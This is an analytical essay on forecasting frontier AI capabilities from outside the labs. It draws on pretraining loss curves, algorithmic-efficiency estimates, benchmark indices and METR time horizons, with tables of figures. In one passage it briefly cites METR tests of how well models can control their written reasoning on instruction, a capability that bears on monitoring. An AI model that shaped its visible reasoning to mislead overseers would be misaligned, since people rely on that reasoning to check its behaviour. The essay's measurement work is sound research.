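The measured loss also depends on when in training the developer measures it. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists changing this final phase as one way a developer could make its loss look worse without hurting the finished model.

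### Faster progress or catching up

Steady growth in compute would not produce an acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop shrinks. Either compute grew or training methods improved unusually fast in 2026, or something held OpenAI back before then.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the second explanation and considers it a mistake that METR left it out. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was close to common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply all the accumulated improvements together and use computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit. The five or six months between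 Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate three to four months for one. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

Some outsiders suspected a problem at the time. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* inferred from OpenAI's decision not to release Orion, which later became GPT-4.5, that the model's performance was not that impressive.

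The loss of GPT-4.5 supports this account. It was 0.876, which is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 possibly took ten times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.178 and an E between 0.5 and 0.7, ten times the compute should have lowered the loss to between 0.77 and 0.84. The compute ratio of 1.7 from Epoch AI's list would fit the actual loss almost exactly if E were 0.6, but that ratio probably reflects the model's benchmark scores rather than the chips that trained it.

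Loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. That is 2.6 times METR's early rate and a little over a third of its later one. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the decline should soon slow to something like this average. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Going from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.69 would take about three months at the recent rate and nine at the average. The two explanations should therefore be fairly easy to tell apart within a year.

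### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own losses. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
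| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss of 0.225 is lower than OpenAI's 0.732, but its model isn't necessarily better, because the two companies used different test data and may also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 500, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 0.4.

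Comparing each company's recent pace with its own past is safer. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at an annual rate of about 0.043 from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. Its pace roughly doubled, while OpenAI's increased by a factor of seven. Even that doubling depends heavily on the unreleased model. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, only about halfway between those of Mythos Preview and the unreleased model. Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling.

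This makes gw's explanation more plausible for much of OpenAI's break, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic seems to have sped up too. Nesov suspects that training methods that became available in 2026 helped, and that both companies keep pretraining older models on more text. The extra pretraining would lower the loss without an entirely new run.

### What data centers could have shown

A forecast based on compute growth alone would have gone wrong in an odd way. Suppose an analyst in March 2023 had known GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code and assumed that OpenAI's training compute would grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for leading models. With an exponent of 0.178, the forecasts would have been:

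| Assumed E | Forecast for December 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Actual loss | About 0.9 | 0.76 |

Every forecast for 2025 is far too low, and accounting for better training methods would have lowered them further. With an E of 0.7, the forecast for late 2026 is almost right. The analyst would have been surprised by the slow years, and then by how quickly OpenAI caught up. A smaller exponent would raise all the forecasts, so the close match in the last column could easily be luck.

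Data center construction could have given some warning of when loss might fall. A 2025 comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would stay on trend until developers completed one-gigawatt sites such as Abilene in 2026, and that the results would show in models through 2027. Abilene's second building started operating in late 2025, shortly before METR's break, so an observer could reasonably have expected larger runs and lower losses in 2026.

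Predicting the sevenfold change in pace, however, would have required knowing that OpenAI's large runs had been disappointing for two years and that its researchers had since fixed the problem. Neither fact was visible from outside the data centers. The power of the data centers OpenAI used grew roughly ninefold in 2024 and 2025, while the loss of its main models barely changed.

At Anthropic, too, the size of individual runs was hard to infer from the infrastructure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 FLOP in about four days at 25% of their 16-bit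 peak.

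## Algorithmic efficiency and why outsiders know little about it

If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish said, some of them advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. An observer who ranked the two companies' models by training compute would then have put them in the wrong order, even with perfect figures. Compute figures leave out algorithmic efficiency, which depends on methods and data that developers mostly keep private.

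### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers can measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency directly by training models with an old method and a new one, using various amounts of compute, and comparing how much each method needs to reach the same quality.

The measured efficiency gain can depend on the level of model quality researchers choose for the comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 2.5.

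Outsiders can't retrain OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they estimate the algorithmic efficiency of leading models from records of past ones. Each record must include a release date, a score and a figure for training compute. Researchers either pick a score and track the smallest amount of compute used to reach it, or fit a statistical model to all the records. For closed models the compute figure is often missing, and inferring it from benchmark scores would make the calculation circular. Loss curves help only if developers also publish the compute used to produce them.

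### Published rates

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three standard test texts, and added time to the Chinchilla formula. A model with N parameters and D tokens, trained in year Y, counts as if it had:

> Effective parameters = N × e^(p × (Y − Y0))
>
> Effective data = D × e^(q × (Y − Y0))

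Y0 is a reference year, and p and q are the rates at which developers learn to use parameters and data better. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q even if actual compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the formula and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x.

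The formula treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since called this clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to 1.5x to 64x a year.

A newer estimate uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks and assumed that:

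> Ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The estimate based on the models with the most efficient methods was a factor of 9.

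These results depend heavily on k, and each family had only four models. Using the k from Llama 2 alone changes the 6x to 4x, and using the k from Llama 3.1 changes it to 20x.

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest rates. For each of 12 score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median rate was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x, and no line included more than eight models. After a critic attributed the high rates to models that used a lot of compute, such as Grok 3, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44x and the median did not change.

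Scher measures catch-up, meaning how quickly someone can reach an existing ability with less compute. Followers know the ability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier. A catch-up rate is therefore the wrong rate for predicting what a leading developer will do with a new data center.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
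|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Pretraining of small models | 1.9x | – |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.1x | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.7x | 1.8x–5.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1x–50x across model families |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | Recent years | All training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
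| Scher | 2023–2025 | All training, catch-up | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%, around his own guess of 20x) |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what researchers count. Estimates limited to pretraining range from about 2x to 3x, and higher estimates include at least some later training.

### Data, model design and later training

To separate the effects of data and model design, Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12.0x over the six years and better model design improved it 3.7x, or about 1.5x and 1.2x a year, and 1.9x a year together. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could get most of the benefit of newer data without changing its model design.

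The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on scrapes of the whole internet, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that such filtering sacrifices some skills. Meta's old Llama 2 probably beats Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody thinks that skill is worth measuring. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from matching the training text to the skills people test. A rate of progress based on benchmarks may predict benchmark scores well but exaggerate how much models have improved at everything else.

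The gain is smaller if data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates it at around 1.6x a year.

Efficiency gains from training after pretraining are the least studied. Anson Ho's essay lists gains of 5x to 30x for individual techniques, and about 10x for early reasoning models on some benchmarks. Its only figure for the yearly rate is an informal 3x from Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for the number. These gains don't lower pretraining loss, so an analyst who includes them in effective compute when calculating that loss will predict too low a value.

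Distillation can make efficiency look much better than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30x, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. The apparent gain also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%.

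### What small experiments cannot show

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Repeating the test at 10^25 FLOP would take about 11 million H100-hours per run at 25% utilization, which would cost more than $20 million at $2 an hour. Only large developers can afford many experiments of that size, and they have little reason to publish the results.

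Some algorithmic improvements bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 352x gain to the change from LSTMs to early Transformers at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. Balancing model size and data as in Chinchilla multiplies the gain by 3.7, and changes that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360x, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x, which is probably less than chips improved over a similar period.

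If this is right, developers got much of their measured progress by applying a few old ideas to larger runs, and a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But the paper's LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 352x figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot.

The rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because it stays at twice theirs.

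Other gains may shrink with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of training data matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to repeat documents dozens of times, which gives worse results than a bigger, messier dataset. Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

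Improvements also interact. In the 2025 experiments on small models, changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x produced a combined gain of only 7.9x. Multiplying the gains claimed in research papers would therefore overestimate a developer's efficiency.

Finally, some methods make a large run possible by preventing it from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment can show little or no gain from such a method, even though a run of 10^26 FLOP might fail without it.

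### Cheaper to train or cheaper to use

The cost of training a model usually isn't public, so outsiders may try to infer it from the price of using the model, which is public. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate of about 3x a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It also cites Epoch AI's eight-month halving time and a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three numbers are close, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, because one comes from prices, one from the loss of models up to 2023, and one from a developer's informal judgment.

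A model's training cost and the price of using it can move in opposite directions. Overtraining a small model takes more compute to reach a given loss but makes the model cheaper to run. A reasoning model may need much less training compute to reach a given score, but each of its answers is more expensive.

### The average rate and one developer's distance from it

An analyst who starts from a reference model with known compute and ability has to estimate two things:

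> Efficiency relative to the reference = r^t × d

Here r is the average gain per year, t is the number of years since the reference model, and d is how much better or worse this developer's methods are than the average at that moment. Nearly all the published research is about r, which matters much less when the reference model is recent. Over three months, a rate of 2x a year gives a gain of 1.2x, and a rate of 50x gives 2.7x. Over three years, the same rates give 8x and 125,000x. The uncertainty about d remains however recent the reference model is.

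Suppose two developers each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run, but one has methods a year ahead of the other's. The table gives the leader's effective compute, which is the amount of compute the follower would need to match the leader's result with its own methods. The last column shows how long the follower would take to catch up through compute alone if its training compute grew 5x a year.

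| Gain per year | Leader's effective compute (FLOP) | Time for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (Gundlach, fixed data and size) | 8 × 10^25 | 3.5 months |
| 6x (from the ECI) | 3 × 10^26 | 13 months |
| 16x (Scher's median) | 8 × 10^26 | 21 months |

The two developers' data centers could be identical in all three cases. At the lowest rate, the leader's advantage would lower its reducible loss by about 8%, which an outsider might not notice. At the highest rate, the follower would be almost two years behind.

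### DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025

DeepSeek's models are the best-known case of an outsider's estimate going wrong because of algorithmic efficiency. R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the pretraining of V3. Its guess for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times as much, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

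Some of the surprise came from comparing different kinds of costs. The $294,000 reported for R1 covers only the training after V3. At the same $2 per chip-hour, V3's final run cost about $5.3 million, 18 times as much, and neither figure includes failed runs or experiments. Comparing $294,000 with an American developer's whole research budget therefore does not measure efficiency.

Time explains another part of the tenfold difference. If o1 used GPT-4o as its base, as Epoch AI assumes, its pretraining methods dated from May 2024 or earlier, about seven months before V3. Ordinary progress over seven months would give a gain of 1.9x at a rate of 3x a year, or 3.8x at a rate of 10x a year. For time alone to explain the full difference, methods would have to improve by about 50x a year, the top of Anson Ho's range.

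DeepSeek also benefited from good timing, because OpenAI had just shown that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning, and copying the idea took little compute compared with pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach R1's score. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

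If the guess for o1 is right, that leaves a factor of roughly 2.6 to 5 for DeepSeek's own advantage. But the guess is a weak basis for this calculation. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o may itself come from benchmark scores, as its figure for GPT-4.5 probably did.

DeepSeek-V2 provides better evidence. It scored like a model with 4.6 times its disclosed compute, although some of that difference could be noise. DeepSeek was probably a few times more efficient than the typical open developer in 2024, but it is much less clear whether it was more efficient than OpenAI. At most of the rates in the table of estimates, someone who had measured DeepSeek's chips perfectly but assumed it used average methods would have underestimated its models by a few months to a year of progress.

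### How fast methods spread

The best argument that developers differ little is that they copy each other quickly. Companies publish papers, release open models and hire each other's researchers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers had reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one company finds a better method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up.

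Measured gaps in ability fit this account. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If followers' methods lag by four to seven months and methods become 10 times as efficient each year, the leader's methods are 2.2 to 3.8 times as efficient as the followers'. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the range is 1.4 to 1.9 times. Followers usually also have less compute, which accounts for some of their lag in ability, so their methods may be even closer to the leader's.

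A developer can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, without knowing how the other model was trained, so a short gap in ability doesn't prove that the methods have spread. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by several times without closing it.

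The gap also looks wider on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a gap of 6–7 months for hacking and other cyber skills. All of these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

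Even the best-funded developers can be slow to benefit from a known method. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups. If so, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of a method the whole industry knew about.

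### AI-assisted research and past rates

None of the rates in the table of estimates covers the models of 2026, when AI was doing much more of the research. If AI doubles the speed of progress, developers make two years' gains in one year. This squares the annual gain, so 3x becomes 9x and 10x becomes 100x.

METR (2026) cites two sets of estimates by researchers of how much AI raises their own productivity. The estimates were about twofold in one survey and about fourfold in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and METR notes that both came with warnings to treat them very cautiously. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that this increase plausibly means individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

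Faster researchers don't produce equally fast progress, however, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. This limit could be severe if the most valuable methods show benefits only at large scale. It might be weaker for work on training data, since automated researchers can test many ways of filtering text on small models.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of overall capability progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company has told investors that it may be about to meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, based on METR's investigation inside the company. nostalgebraist's explanation would account for the same speed-up even if AI had not contributed to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)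 also attributed an earlier acceleration, seen on three of four measures, to reasoning models.

The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss curve is inconclusive, because it may reflect two years of delayed human research. But an analyst should no longer treat the old rates as an upper limit. AI assistance could also widen the differences between developers, since those with the strongest private models would gain the most from it.

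### Whether this is the largest unknown

Algorithmic efficiency is the largest unknown in the chain if the reference model is a year old or more. If the model is very recent, algorithmic efficiency is about as uncertain as the share of chips a developer gives to its largest run, which has an error factor of 3.

The calculation uses Anson Ho's guess of 10x a year for algorithmic efficiency. His 80% range is 2x to 50x, a factor of 5 either way, which becomes a factor of about 8 for a 90% range. A factor of 3 at 90% is a reasonable judgment for how far a developer is from the average. This is narrower than the factor of 5 at the upper end of Epoch AI's benchmark test because that figure includes errors in the method. It also fits the gaps of 1.4x to 3.8x implied by the lag of open and Chinese models.

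| Age of the reference model | Error factor from the average rate | Error factor with the developer's distance included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 8 | 10 |
| 2 years | 62 | About 70 |

Pretraining-only estimates are smaller, but anyone who uses them has to add the gains from later training separately. Methods spread quickly, which is a good reason to keep the factor for one developer's distance near 3. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the average rate, which causes most of the error once the reference model is old.

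Frontier developers rarely disclose their compute, so it is hard to find a recent frontier model to use as a reference. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report has the necessary detail, and using its model would reduce the error from the average rate. However, a leading developer's methods may be well ahead of Microsoft's, and the analyst would still have to guess how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic is.

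## From pretraining loss to what a model can do

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compares them on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (RL). Even perfect predictions of both losses would have given an analyst no reason to expect any difference in ability.

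Ho and colleagues provide a way to express such gaps as training compute. On their scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, and ability in the Llama families rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7):

> (2.51 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168 ≈ 4.4
>
> e^4.4 ≈ 80

To match o3 through compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about 80 times GPT-4o's training compute. Estimates based on individual Llama families range from 40 to 480 times. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4o's compute, that 80-fold increase would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

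The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other models, relative to the first model listed from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 7 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 21 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 2.6 |
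| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 11 |

GPT-4.5 is the only model in the table that improved mainly through pretraining. Its factor of 7 is not far from the tenfold increase in actual compute that outsiders inferred from OpenAI's remark.

### Within one model family

Loss is a much better guide to capability when a developer changes the amount of compute and keeps the data, design and later training the same. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Among models that differ only in compute, average performance over many tasks improves fairly smoothly as loss falls.

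Scores on a single task are harder to predict. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of these problems. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 98% it solves 67%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the right option relative to the wrong ones, and the average loss over a large text barely reflects this.

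According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But that model was also trained with a particular amount of RL, and another developer's model could predict text equally well without being as good at mathematics.

### What happens after pretraining

RL makes a model better at breaking a problem into steps, checking its work and trying another approach, none of which affects the base model's loss.

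The gains in the table don't measure the effect of RL alone, because the later models also use more computation on each answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and colleagues use a score from a setting that allows about 64,000 tokens of reasoning. With both RL and the extra computation included, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

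A model can use extra computation while answering to reason for longer or to make repeated attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If someone could recognize the correct answers and let the model keep trying, its success rate would rise from around half to around two thirds. It might also solve some of the tasks it had always failed.

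However, more computation does not always help. When METR (2026) raised the token limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, the length of task the model could handle barely changed.

The same experiments tested agent software, which gives a model tools such as a command line and returns the results to it. METR compared two companies' programs, each optimized for that company's models, with its own general-purpose ones, resampling the results many times to see whether the ranking was stable. Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's program in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better, but doubts that the improvement would exceed a factor of two. All of the programs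 gave the models tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tools themselves add.

Testers can also miss an ability because they put too little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing an ability out of a model. METR's *Notes* gives an example from tests of how well models can control their written reasoning when told to. A small amount of extra training raised the average success rate of four models from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those used in the training. Someone who tested only the original models would have measured about a third of the later success rate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high effort on agent software, tools and prompts.

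An outsider who estimates a single training run sees none of these differences. A model's ability also depends on the rest of the developer's chips, because a company with more of them can run longer reasoning and more attempts when the model answers.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gives each model one ability score, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D:

> Expected score on a benchmark = σ(α × (C − D))

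Here σ(x) is the S-shaped function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks.

The public index adjusts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval more than twice as wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. At the average Llama rate, the full interval corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute for o3 and more than 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Intervals are likely to be wide for the strongest models because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure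 them well.

The intervals omit some sources of error in the index. Developers can optimize their models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Specialization is also lost in a single number. Claude models tend to do better than their ability scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images.

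Scores from different versions of the index also aren't interchangeable. According to a web profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points on Anthropic's version but only about 18 on the public scale, judging by Ho and colleagues' scores.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure with a more familiar unit. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, has a model attempt it several times, and fits a curve:

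> Probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

The variable t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in much less time.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in March 2026. METR (2026), in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, examined how far different choices would move such estimates:

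| Source of uncertainty or change in method | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| A different curve for success rates | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, plausibly 0–60% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

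Most of the changes lower the estimates for recent models, so the published figures are more likely to be too high than too low. Succeeding at more of the easy tasks can also lower a model's estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Its failures on those tasks flattened the curve, and the flatter curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

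The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of its human testers' individual attempt times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For tasks that no human attempted, 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

METR had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. By May 2026, METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Forecasts are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four models of progress fit METR's data equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

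In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the precision of time-horizon measurements. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because a program can check the answers. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

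### Why an error in compute has no single equivalent in ability

A training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP uses twice as much computation as one of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a model with 150 points isn't 15% more able than one with 130. The size of a point depends on how the researchers set up the scale. If Ho and colleagues doubled every ability and difficulty and halved every slope, their formula would predict the same benchmark scores. A time horizon has a real unit, but doubling it from one minute to two may have little in common with doubling it from eight hours to 16.

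Ho and colleagues also found a close relationship between their ability scores (C) and METR's results, with time horizon in minutes roughly equal to e^(3.69 × C − 4.58). The next table shows what tripling training compute would do, given this relationship and the average Llama rate, if everything else stayed the same. The three benchmarks are hypothetical, and each has a slope of 5.

| Measure | Before | After tripling compute |
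|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | 150 | 154.4 |
| Time horizon | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Very hard benchmark | 2% | 5% |
| Medium benchmark | 50% | 72% |
| Nearly solved benchmark | 95% | 98% |

A threefold error in compute could therefore mean an error of 22 percentage points on one test and 3 on another. The doubled time horizon is also an average, and the increase would be between 1.6x and 2.3x if calculated from the individual Llama families.

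The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is four times the gain from tripling compute. Someone who knew the training compute exactly but assumed the wrong kind of later training could therefore make a larger error than someone whose compute estimate was off by a factor of three.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast the best models were improving and found one in April 2024, when the annual gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69. This 1.95x acceleration is just below the twofold change that their test required. In simulations with steady progress, the test also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

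In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% from April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October. OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September, so either something else also contributed to the ECI's acceleration or the fitted date is a little early.

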